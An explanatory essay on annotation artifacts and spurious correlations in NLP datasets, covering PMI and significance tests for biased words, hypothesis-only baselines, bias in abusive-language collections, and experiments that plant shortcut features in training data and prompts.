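*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the hypotheses alone reveal a great deal about their labels. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis mentions "at least three people", the neutral one says she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction has her "not taking money" for them. Many workers similarly made a detail vaguer for entailment, invented a purpose for neutral and negated something for contradiction. The researchers call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts.

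To find them, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. A PMI of zero means no association, and a positive value means the two occur together more often than they would by chance. In the forum example, 450 of the 1,000 training posts contain "immigrants", 500 are hateful and 400 are both, so the PMI is log(0.4 / (0.45 × 0.5)), or about 0.58 with natural logarithms.

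PMI can overstate how strongly a rare word is associated with a label. A word that occurs once in the corpus appears under only one label, so it gets the highest possible score, which is log 3, or about 1.10, when there are three equally common labels. Gururangan and colleagues corrected for this by adding 100 to each word's count under each label. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, then has counts of 103, 100 and 100, and its PMI drops to about 0.02, while one that occurs 3,000 times, always in contradictions, keeps a PMI of about 1.04.

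With this adjustment, the words most typical of contradictions included "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat". Someone asleep cannot be doing most of what captions describe, and many of the photographs showed dogs, which a hypothesis about a cat would contradict. Entailed hypotheses tended to contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", while neutral ones tended to add details that a caption leaves open, such as "tall", "sad" and "first". Workers probably picked up some of these habits from the instructions, which illustrated the task with two dogs running through a field. The sample answers were about animals outdoors, puppies running "to catch a stick" and pets sitting on a couch. Every worker saw that example, so hiring more workers would not cancel the bias.

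The length of a hypothesis was also a clue to its label. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Workers also seem to have produced some entailments by deleting words from the premise. Every word also appeared in the premise in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones.

### Allowing for how often a word occurs

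Adding 100 to each count is an arbitrary choice, and so is the cut-off between a high PMI and a low one. Gardner and colleagues replaced both with a significance test. If a word occurs *n* times, and a share p̂ of those occurrences comes under a given label, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p₀ is the share to expect if the word and the label are unrelated. The denominator is the standard deviation of the observed share, so *z* measures how many standard deviations separate it from the expected one.

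They applied the test to about 28,000 distinct words in SNLI, with p₀ equal to one third because the three labels are equally common. At a 1% significance level, about 280 of 28,000 unbiased words would fail by chance for any one label. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The corrected level is 0.01/28,000, or roughly 0.00000036, which requires *z* to reach about 5. For a word with 100 occurrences, about 57% of them must come under one label to reach that threshold, and for a word with 10,000 occurrences, the required share is less than 36%.

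This is why very common words fail the test. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest *z* for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. Gardner and colleagues explain that the label shares for such words often differ only slightly from one third, but the words occur so often that chance is not a plausible explanation. The bamboo example illustrates the connection with neutral hypotheses, because its invented purpose, "to help provide for her family", contains both "for" and "to". A PMI ranking would probably miss these common words, because with balanced labels it depends only on the share of a word's examples that have the label, not on how many examples there are.

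A large *z* can reflect a large corpus rather than a large bias. For a fixed share, *z* grows with the square root of *n*, so a corpus a quarter of the size gives values half as large. When Gardner and colleagues took a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words failed the test, although the workers' habits were the same. Anyone reviewing a corpus needs both PMI, which measures how strong an association is, and *z*, which measures how hard it would be to explain by chance.

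### A phrase with 21 occurrences

The test can be tried on the phrase "all immigrants", which OpenAI's classifier flagged as hateful and which came with an undesired label in 17 of 21 training examples. Neither OpenAI's researchers nor Gardner and colleagues made the following calculation. With an expected share of one half, the observed share of 0.81 gives

z = (0.81 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 21) ≈ 2.8

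This is well below the threshold of about 5 for a search through 28,000 words. The formula's approximation is poor for small counts, but the exact binomial test leads to the same conclusion. The probability of 17 or more out of 21 by chance is about 0.0036, which is about ten thousand times too high to pass. The phrase would need about 65 occurrences, with the same proportion of hateful examples, to reach the threshold. Even if all 21 examples had been hateful, it would have narrowly missed.

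The examples came from HateCheck, where 68.8% of the texts are hateful, so that share is a more natural baseline than one half. A random sample of 21 HateCheck texts would include about 14 hateful ones. Against this baseline, *z* is only 1.2, and the exact probability of 17 or more hateful texts is about 0.17. The phrase's count is therefore not unusual for HateCheck, and at the same proportion the phrase would need nearly 360 occurrences to pass the corrected test.

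OpenAI mixed these examples with a great deal of other text, and using the combined training set as the background could reverse the result. If, say, 10% of that set was hateful, only about two of the 21 texts would be hateful by chance, and 17 would pass even the strictest test. But many other words that people use when they discuss hatred would pass too, including harmless ones.

In a balanced corpus, a search through every word would miss this phrase, but a model could still learn it. The Bonferroni correction protects an analyst from false alarms, but training has no equivalent safeguard, so each of the 21 examples changes the model's weights whether or not the pattern is statistically significant. Searching for phrases as well as words makes detection even harder, because a vocabulary of 28,000 words allows 784 million two-word sequences. This raises the threshold to about 6.7 and the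 number of occurrences needed at this proportion to nearly 120.

Someone who decides in advance to check only "all immigrants" needs no correction for multiple tests. Against an expected share of one half, a *z* of 2.8 is then significant at the 1% level. Checking a list of group names, products or places that a developer has reason to worry about can therefore reveal more than searching the whole vocabulary, at least for rare expressions.

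### Classifiers that see only part of the text

Testing words one at a time also misses weak clues that add up. None of the five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of them, so no single word gives away many labels. A partial-input baseline measures the combined effect of such clues. This classifier is given only part of each example, and the label should not be predictable from that part. If the classifier is still more accurate than guessing, the part contains clues.

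Gururangan and colleagues gave only the hypotheses from SNLI to a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of adjacent words. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the test examples, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label. Some of the correct answers must be luck, although the researchers conclude that artifacts are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI. If the classifier recognised the label in a share *k* of cases and guessed among three labels in the rest, then k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.67, so *k* is about one half.

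Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six, it beat a baseline that always predicts the most common label. The gain was largest on SNLI, at 69.0% against 34.3%, and was also high on MultiNLI. People had written the hypotheses for these two datasets. The other eight consisted of automatically paired or edited sentences, and on four of them the network did no better than the baseline.

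Two of the remaining datasets produced such a result for different reasons. One, FN+, contains sentences in which software had replaced a word, sometimes badly, as in "That is the way the system creations". Hardly any single word in it predicts the label, yet the network scored about four percentage points above the baseline. Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the hypotheses. Of those the network had correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed. The network had apparently learned to recognise broken grammar, which word counts would not have revealed.

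The other dataset, SPR, concerns the participants in an event, for example whether they were sentient. The network reached 86.6% without reading the premise, above the best published result for systems that did read it. It could classify experts as sentient and a campaign as not sentient. This is real knowledge about the world, and Poliak and colleagues accept that it is not strictly wrong for a model to use it. A high partial-input score shows that the labels are predictable from that part of the text, but finding out why requires further investigation.

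The SNLI corpus has not changed, so its artifacts remain. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a hypothesis-only model whose strongest signs of contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". A simple classifier could use the words of a hypothesis, including its negations, to predict with more than 78% accuracy whether that model would be confident about it.

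Single texts, such as reviews, have no premise to remove. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) instead deleted everything except stop words (common function words such as "and", "of" and "the") and shuffled what was left. They then trained BERT on the shuffled stop words for six tasks, each with two equally common labels, so guessing would score 50%.

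| Task | Shuffled stop words only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 77.3% | 97.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | 68.7% | 94.2% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 63.1% | 66.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 60.5% | 85.2% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 60.3% | 92.4% |
| Emotions in tweets | 57.8% | 98.4% |

The BoolQ row is the most worrying, because BERT did only slightly better with the full question and passage than with unordered function words alone. The sentiment results need more caution, because the standard list from which Liusie and colleagues took their stop words includes "no" and "not", and frequent use of "not" may well be a real sign of a negative review. Zhu and colleagues left negations out of their own stop-word list, presumably for that reason.

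Zhu and colleagues used their measure to compare datasets, treating stop words, punctuation and, for sentence pairs, shared words as the suspected shortcuts. MultiNLI required about 0.4 nats more information per example beyond these shortcuts than a collection of paired questions from the website Quora, and about 0.25 nats more than IMDB. (A nat is a unit of information, and a fair coin toss yields 0.69 nats.) Some of this difference may reflect the number of labels. MultiNLI's three labels allow up to 1.10 nats per example, while the other datasets have two labels each, which allow up to 0.69.

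### When a language model writes the examples

Developers increasingly ask language models to write training examples, which is cheaper than paying crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested whether this removes the artifacts. They gave several language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the corpus's training captions. They checked 300 examples from each source by hand and then trained hypothesis-only classifiers.

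| Author of the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with | Accuracy from word counts, hypothesis only | Accuracy of BERT, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 92.7% | 64% | 72% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 89.7% | 85% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 92% | 96% |

GPT-4's labels were at least as accurate as the crowd workers', but the label could be predicted from its hypotheses alone far more often. Checking labels one by one would not have exposed the problem, because each example was fine individually. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. Based on the published counts, roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions seem to mention swimming. "To" and "for" again indicate a neutral hypothesis, but much more strongly. In GPT-4's text, 85% of the 7,087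 occurrences of "to" are in neutral hypotheses (*z* of about 92).

The language models also shared some of the crowd workers' habits. A BERT classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 72% on other human hypotheses and 88% on GPT-4's. This may be because people and models received the same instructions, and many of the words that give away the label in the models' hypotheses, such as "There" and "couch", appear in the prompt. A model that repeats one solution thousands of times also produces data like that of a single annotator with very strong habits.

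These generators date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak did not filter the output or ask for variety. Newer models with better prompts may produce fewer spurious features. The study still gives a good reason to run a partial-input test on generated data, because the test takes little effort and skipping it risks training a classifier that relies on mentions of swimming pools.

### How researchers collected abusive posts

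Artifacts in SNLI come from people writing sentences on request. Collections of abusive language mostly contain posts that people wrote for their own reasons, and the distortion comes from how those posts are chosen and labelled. Choosing posts is difficult because abuse is rare. By one estimate, between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 might contain only ten abusive ones. Researchers therefore look for abuse where they expect to find it.

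*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compares six widely used English datasets. For three of them, the collectors started with a roughly random sample and added posts likely to be abusive, such as those by users blocked from Wikipedia for personal attacks. For the other three, the collectors searched for particular topics. The best-known of these three contains 16,165 tweets, 35.3% of them abusive, which Waseem and Hovy gathered in 2016 using search terms likely to turn up abuse.

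In a PMI ranking, the ten words most typical of abuse in a nearly random Twitter sample were almost all insults or swear words, while those in Waseem and Hovy's tweets included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". Many of the sexist tweets in their collection are about whether women should commentate on football, and the collection contains few ordinary tweets about sport to balance them. In another of the topic-based collections, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts, although only 14.3% of all posts were abusive. That is a *z* of about 30, so in this case a search of the whole vocabulary would have found the problem easily.

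Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but the researchers judged at most 5% of the 500 to be abusive, so at least 325 were false positives. When they removed 25 topic words from the original collection, at most about 0.2% of its vocabulary, the classifier's F1 score on held-out tweets fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Some of the original score had therefore come from words that reflected how the collectors had searched for tweets.

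A count of tweets by author showed that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could therefore do well by learning how three people write. Some researchers later added author information to their classifiers and reported good results on this collection. Wiegand and colleagues doubt that the gain would carry over to a platform where abuse comes from thousands of accounts.

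The six collections also came from different websites, so it is open to dispute how much of this is due to the search for topics. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) removed that difference by drawing both kinds of sample from the same large collection. In comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the F1 score for abusive posts was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with topic-based ones. In a larger collection of comments on news articles, the scores were 33.7 and 28.9. The scores differed more between the two websites than between the two ways of sampling, and Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text may matter more than the sampling method.

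Their experiment shows that abuse is harder to detect within a contentious topic. However, they always tested a classifier on posts from the sample it had trained on, so any bias in the sample was also in the test. The experiment therefore does not measure how many harmless posts a classifier would flag if it had learned to treat the topic itself as a sign of abuse, which is the question the football tweets raise.

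Labels can be biased even when the sample is not. Razo and Kübler summarise work by Sap and colleagues (2019), who traced racial bias in these collections to annotators unfamiliar with African-American English. These annotators tend to read its ordinary expressions as offensive, and a classifier trained on their labels reproduces the mistake. Annotators who were prompted to consider the dialect and the author's likely race labelled fewer tweets in African-American English as abusive.

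Word counts are a poor way to find this kind of bias. Even in the nearly random Twitter sample, two of the five words with the highest PMI are spellings of the n-word that some Black speakers use in friendly conversation. The high PMI could mean that most of the tweets containing them were abusive, or that annotators misread many friendly ones, and the counts would be the same in both cases. Someone who knows the dialect would have to relabel the tweets to find out which.

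### From a suspicious count to a shortcut

The same ambiguity affects words unrelated to dialect. "Animal" signals entailment in SNLI partly because dogs are animals, which a model needs to learn. Gardner and colleagues also tested verb-preposition pairs as predictors of which word a prepositional phrase attaches to. In "ate spaghetti with forks" the phrase attaches to the verb, and in "ate spaghetti with meatballs" it attaches to the noun. The pair "have" and "of" stood out, but they do not regard it as an artifact, because in modern English "of" almost never attaches to "have".

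Deleting every suspicious example is risky because it can remove what the model should learn and create a new artifact. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing all contradictions containing "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so a model could learn to treat it as evidence against contradiction.

Counting also finds only the features the analyst chose to count. Gardner and colleagues removed punctuation from SNLI before running their test. That was reasonable, but the same step would have hidden a fault that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's moderation system. The system gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful examples were short tweets. Markov and colleagues also warn that a model can learn to flag "X is hateful" for any X. Counting single words would not detect a sentence pattern like this,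 or bad grammar.

Even a strong and clearly spurious association may have little effect on the trained model. To test whether models had learned the biases they found, Gardner and colleagues took a language model trained on SNLI and gave it one word at a time, with nothing else in either sentence. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* with the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In the same comparison on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues caution that a model may treat a word differently in a normal sentence.

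Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. Three leading models of the time, which read both the premise and the hypothesis, scored 92% to 93% on the first group and 69% to 73% on the second. The gap is consistent with the models relying on artifacts but doesn't prove it, because hypotheses without an obvious clue may also need more careful reasoning.

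Two models trained on the same data, and therefore with the same counts, can differ in how much they rely on spurious features. Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on complete IMDB reviews, along with a second network that had the same design but lacked BERT's earlier training on general text. Both then classified tweets by emotion. The second network's decisions clearly followed the stop words that had gone with praise or criticism on IMDB, whereas BERT's did so only slightly. BERT was also more accurate, at 71.2% against 59.1%.

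## Experiments that plant a shortcut on purpose

Word counts show which words are correlated with each label, but not whether a classifier uses them. Experimenters can test this by creating a correlation themselves. They choose a feature with no bearing on the label, add it to the training texts at a known rate for each label, and train a classifier. Then they test the classifier on texts where the feature is missing or appears with a different label than it usually did in training. If two training sets differ only in the planted feature, that feature must have caused any difference between the resulting classifiers, apart from random variation between runs. Repeating the experiment with a weaker correlation shows how the effect depends on the correlation's strength.

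Because the experimenter picks the feature and its strength, the results can't show how common or strong such features are in real data. Many planted words always appear with the same label, whereas some of the SNLI words that failed the significance test appeared with one label only slightly more than the expected third of the time.

### A word tied to a star rating

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews, which have ratings from one to five stars. They first deleted the word wherever it already occurred. They then inserted it into none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. To weaken the correlation, they multiplied these rates by a factor λ. One test set had the same pattern as the training data at full strength, and another had the pattern reversed.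 With 1,000 reviews of each rating, the number containing "honestly" would be:

| Rating | Training, λ = 1 | Training, λ = 0.6 | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 stars | 250 | 150 | 750 |
| 3 stars | 500 | 300 | 500 |
| 4 stars | 750 | 450 | 250 |
| 5 stars | 1,000 | 600 | 0 |

A classifier that used only this word would be most accurate if it predicted five stars when the word is present and one star when it is absent. With the shortcut at full strength, that rule gets 2,000 of the 5,000 training reviews right, or 40%, compared with 20% for guessing. In the reversed test, it gets none right.

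When λ is lowered to 0.6, 40% of the reviews containing "honestly" still have five stars (600 of 1,500). But the word's absence becomes less informative, because 400 of the 3,500 reviews without it now have five stars, compared with none at full strength.

After training at full strength, BERT correctly classified 63.4% of the ordinary test reviews and 36.4% of the reversed ones. It had evidently combined the word with the rest of the review, because relying on the word alone would have given 40% and 0%. The 27-point gap somewhat overstates the harm, since the planted word raises the first score as well as lowering the second.

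Zhou and colleagues also measured the word's influence on individual predictions with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the tokens of the text. In a sample of 100 reviews, "honestly" added an average of 1.58 to BERT's score for five stars, while other tokens contributed about −0.01 each. After training at λ = 0.8, with the word planted a fifth less often, it added only 0.53, perhaps because the training data now included five-star reviews without it.

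### Synonyms, styles and topics

A developer who knew that "honestly" was the shortcut could delete it, so Zhou and colleagues planted six other features that are harder to remove. In one version, they drew the inserted phrase from 15 synonyms, including "frankly speaking". In another, each review began with a sentence about where the reviewer had written it, and high ratings were associated with countries and low ratings with cities. In two style versions, they had Llama 2 70B rewrite the reviews, using formal or casual language in one and the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway in the other.

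The last two features involved topics. The task was to predict a beer's rating for palate, or how it feels in the mouth. The researchers added a passage about either aroma or appearance to each review, choosing aroma more often when the palate rating was high. In a second version, they always added an aroma passage whose rating matched the palate rating. The reversed test paired palate reviews with aroma reviews of a different rating.

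The table shows how far macro F1, which gives every rating equal weight, fell from the ordinary test to the reversed test after training at full strength. The first five rows are for Yelp and the last two are for beer reviews.

| Planted feature | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Synonyms of "honestly" | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
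| Country or city | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Formal or casual style | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| Aroma or appearance mentioned | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Aroma rating matches palate rating | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

In the countries and cities row, none of the place names used for testing had appeared in the labelled training reviews. BERT had learned to associate countries in general with high ratings, and it applied that rule to unseen names such as "Austria". A search for individual suspicious words could easily miss this shortcut, because each of the 150 training countries would be fairly rare.

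The Llama models mostly lost less than BERT, but they were still vulnerable to shortcuts. On a third dataset, of short comments labelled by emotion, each of them lost more than 30 points when the shortcut was formal or casual style, and also when it was the imitation of famous authors. Their smaller losses on Yelp sometimes came with lower scores overall, and a model that learns less from the training data is also less likely to learn its shortcuts. With the country and city sentences, for example, Llama 2 7B scored 45.9 on the ordinary test, while BERT scored 65.2.

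Larger models did not consistently do better in these results. Llama 2 13B lost more than the 7B version on every row of the table, although Zhou and colleagues do not mark its largest loss, 56.2 points, as statistically significant. The place names barely affected Llama 3 8B, but it did worse than BERT on formality and on matching aroma ratings. The researchers suggest that a better model may detect subtler features and so become more susceptible to them. That is plausible, but three models that also differ in training data and design are too few to test it.

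Zhou and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to resist spurious features, but none resisted all seven. One of them, A2R, selects the sentences that justify a prediction. Its score fell by only 0.4 points with the place names on Yelp, probably because it could discard the whole planted sentence, but by 32.0 points with formality, which affects every sentence.

The style results are less certain than those for inserted words, because rewriting a lukewarm review can change how favourable it is, and then the original rating no longer fits. The researchers checked samples by hand and with GPT-4o, but acknowledge that these checks were basic.

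### What happens to the planted word inside the model

In a language model, every token has a representation, a list of numbers that changes as the model learns. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, examined how these representations change when a neutral word appears only in texts with one label. To create this correlation, they removed every negative review containing "book" and every positive review containing "movie" from a set of Amazon reviews. They also removed every harmless comment containing "people" from a set of online comments. This is the extreme case of selective collection, where the rejection probability is 1.

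They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, training the pretrained model further on the labelled texts. It classified 95.7% of Amazon reviews correctly when they were filtered in the same way, but only 53.3% of unfiltered reviews containing "book" or "movie", little better than guessing. The same model trained on an equally large random sample scored 95.6% on those unfiltered reviews, so the filtering had caused the failure. For comments containing "people", accuracy was 50.3% after training on filtered data and 82.2% after training on unfiltered data.

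To see how fine-tuning had changed the model's representations of these words, the researchers fed it each word in its vocabulary separately and compared the representations it produced. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "disappointing", "flawed" and "wasted". "Book" moved from near "store" and "library" to near "perfect" and "remarkable", while "people" ended up near insults. In effect, the model treated the planted words as if they expressed the label themselves.

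Chew and colleagues also turned this movement into a score:

(1/K) × Σ |f\*(Nᵢ before) − f\*(Nᵢ after)|

Here the Nᵢ are the *K* = 100 nearest neighbours of a word, and f\* is a reference classifier trained on unfiltered data. The score is the average change in f\*'s probability of the positive label when the new neighbours replace the old ones. It was 67.4 percentage points for "movie" after training on the filtered data and 0.09 after training on the unfiltered data. For "film", for which the researchers planted no shortcut, it was 0.03 in both cases. The change was therefore specific to "movie", even though "film" had been one of its closest neighbours.

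The planted words still drifted towards words of praise or criticism when they matched their labels only 80% or 90% of the time, and the drift was clearer at 90%. Chew and colleagues found similar changes for correlations they had not planted. In one set of film reviews, 92% of the texts with "Spielberg" were positive, and after fine-tuning the name was close to "exquisite" and "remarkable". In the online comments, "Canada" moved from near "Spain" and "Australia" to near "hypocrisy" and "ridiculous".

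The researchers see this misplacement as the main problem, and the evidence partly supports them. When they penalised changes to the model's original weights, accuracy on reviews with the planted words rose from 53.3% to 91.3%. But a classifier can learn the shortcut even when its representations don't change. When they froze the language model and trained only the final layer, which turns representations into labels, accuracy was 12.2 points lower on reviews with the planted words than on the filtered test.

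Most of the information about sentiment also survived the biased fine-tuning. Retraining only the final layer on unfiltered reviews raised accuracy from 53.3% to 88.9%, closing about five sixths of the gap to the model trained on unfiltered data throughout. Much of the error therefore came from how the final layer used the representations, even though the representations of the planted words had moved.

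### How much pretraining it takes to prefer grammar

Pretraining on general text might make a model less likely to use a superficial feature. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much text this takes. They pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on roughly 30 billion. They then fine-tuned every model on artificial tasks in which a grammatical rule and a superficial one fitted the labels equally well.

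In one task, a positive example was "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase", and a negative example was "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase". The label could depend on whether the main verb ends in "-ing" or on whether the sentence contains "the". Test sentences had only one of these properties, so a model's answers showed which rule it had learned. The researchers combined four grammatical features with five superficial ones, such as sentence length and capitalisation, to make 20 tasks.

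The researchers first checked that a model could learn each feature when nothing else predicted the label. Most models did so almost perfectly, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words struggled with two of the grammatical features. But when a grammatical rule and a superficial rule both fit the training data, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words generally followed the superficial one. Only the public version showed any consistent preference for grammatical rules, and even it often used the superficial one.

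The researchers then replaced a few of the training sentences with ones that only the grammatical rule could explain, which showed more clearly how strong the preference was. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule when such sentences made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely. In a task that set irregular past-tense verbs against capitalisation, the public version needed only 10 such sentences among 10,000.

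Pretraining can therefore counteract simplicity bias, but a model needs much less text to recognise a grammatical feature than to prefer it. Finding the right feature in a model's representations does not show that the fine-tuned classifier will use it. The comparison with the public model isolates the effect of the amount of pretraining text less well than the others, because that model's text also included news and web pages. Preferences also varied by feature, with most models relying little on sentence length but heavily on capitalisation.

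### Examples that fit two rules in a prompt

A developer can also build a classifier without changing a model's weights, by putting a few labelled examples in the prompt and asking for the label of a new text. Such a prompt is almost always underspecified, meaning that more than one rule fits the examples. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave prompts to two versions of GPT-3, each with 16 examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a favourable film review and every text labelled 0 was an unfavourable restaurant review. The models had to label texts such as favourable restaurant reviews, for which sentiment and topic give different answers.

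The original GPT-3 and a version that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions both relied much more on sentiment than on topic, length, punctuation or the presence of a word such as "food". Neither had a clear bias toward either toxicity or features such as the gender or religion mentioned in a comment. The two models differed considerably on natural language inference. When the labels fitted both entailment and the source of the text (government documents or fiction), the original classified by source in 87.9% of the test cases and the instruction-trained version in 28.7%. When the labels fitted both entailment and word overlap, the original classified by overlap in 69.5% of cases and the instruction-trained version in 39.2%.

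Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the alternative rule. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words describing the source raised the instruction-trained model's use of the source from 28.7% to 95.5%. Word overlap was much harder to impose. Explicitly instructing the model to use overlap slightly lowered its use, to 35.4%. Even when half of the examples in the prompt contradicted the entailment rule, the model followed overlap in only 51.9% of the test cases. A developer can't assume that a few corrective examples in a prompt will work as well as Warstadt and colleagues' clarifying sentences did in training.

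This preference for familiar tasks should protect against some shortcuts, but only to a limited extent. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) put four examples in each prompt and added an irrelevant word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the examples with one label. They then added the same trigger to test texts with the opposite label. OPT-13B, an openly available model from Meta, classified 96.0% of ordinary film-review sentences correctly, but its accuracy fell to 62.3% when the planted sentence was added.

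Adding the triggers only to the prompt changed accuracy by less than 7 points, and adding them only to the test texts changed it by less than 4. The large losses occurred when the trigger appeared in both the prompt and the test texts, which is good evidence that the models had inferred a link between trigger and label.

Putting the trigger in more examples did not always do more damage. In prompts with eight examples, putting it in one did more damage than putting it in four. Tang and colleagues interpret this as showing how readily the models detect shortcuts, but that does not explain why the additional examples weakened the effect. The trigger did the most damage at the end of the text.

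Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their results only partly support this. GPT-2 large lost far more accuracy to the planted word than the smaller GPT-2, but the smaller model had little to lose because its accuracy on ordinary texts was already at chance level. Among four sizes of OPT, the largest lost the most accuracy on film reviews, but on product reviews with the planted sentence it lost 34.6 points and the smallest lost 49.8. When the task was to extract a film director's name, the loss from a planted word fell from 15.6 points in the smallest OPT model to 6.6 in the largest.

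### Confident errors about invented people

More recent experiments do not suggest that scale alone removes the problem. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (November 2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues planted correlations between surnames and personal details in a set of 20,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birth city, a university and an employer. The researchers used templates to write descriptions of half of these people, trained language models on the descriptions, and then asked the models about individual attributes. The task is question answering, but each attribute has a limited set of values, so a question about someone's birth city resembles classification with a label for every city.

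A number ρ between 0 and 1 set the strength of the correlation. With probability ρ, a person's attribute was the one assigned to their surname, and otherwise it was a random choice from all *m* possible values. The chance that the surname gave the right answer was therefore

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

With ρ = 0.9 and 100 possible cities, about 90.1% of people were born in the city associated with their surname. A model that has never seen a description of a person can therefore guess the birth city from the surname and usually be right. But it will guess the same way, with much the same confidence, for the one in ten born elsewhere.

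Software that looks for made-up answers often relies on signs of uncertainty, such as a low probability for the chosen words. Wang and colleagues tested several such measures, along with a probe that looks for errors in the model's internal activity. Some worked well when surnames carried no information, but performance fell sharply as ρ increased. The same thing happened when they added the invented people to SmolLM2, an existing language model with 1.7 billion weights. A developer who sends only low-confidence classifications to a human reviewer could miss similar errors.

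The researchers also trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. As the surname correlation grew stronger, the models refused less often and became worse at recalling facts about people they had seen. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion weights did not prevent either effect.

A simplified mathematical model shows why confidence is a poor guide here. The label is +1 or −1, and in one region of the input space a spurious feature matches it 99% of the time. When the feature indicates +1, the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and when it indicates −1, the average is −0.98. A predictor that has learned this pattern gives scores close to these averages, even for inputs it has never seen. In another region the labels are random, and the score for a new input is close to zero. A detector that flags scores with an absolute value below a threshold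 can catch guesses in the random region, but any threshold below 0.98 will miss the errors in the first region, where the feature doesn't match the label. Wang and colleagues prove this for kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide neural networks under certain conditions, but not for language models as developers train them.

### Evidence from current and reasoning models

Outside researchers can't plant a correlation in the training data of the largest models, so the evidence for those models is less direct. Wang and colleagues gave factual questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models. In place of ρ, they measured how often the people and things named in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. The more often they appeared together, the more confident the models were and the more consistently they repeated an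 answer, even when it was wrong. For the two smaller models, most detection methods did barely better than chance on the answers with the strongest associations. This resembles the surname result, but the researchers observed these associations instead of setting them, so questions about closely associated subjects may differ in other ways that also affect confidence.

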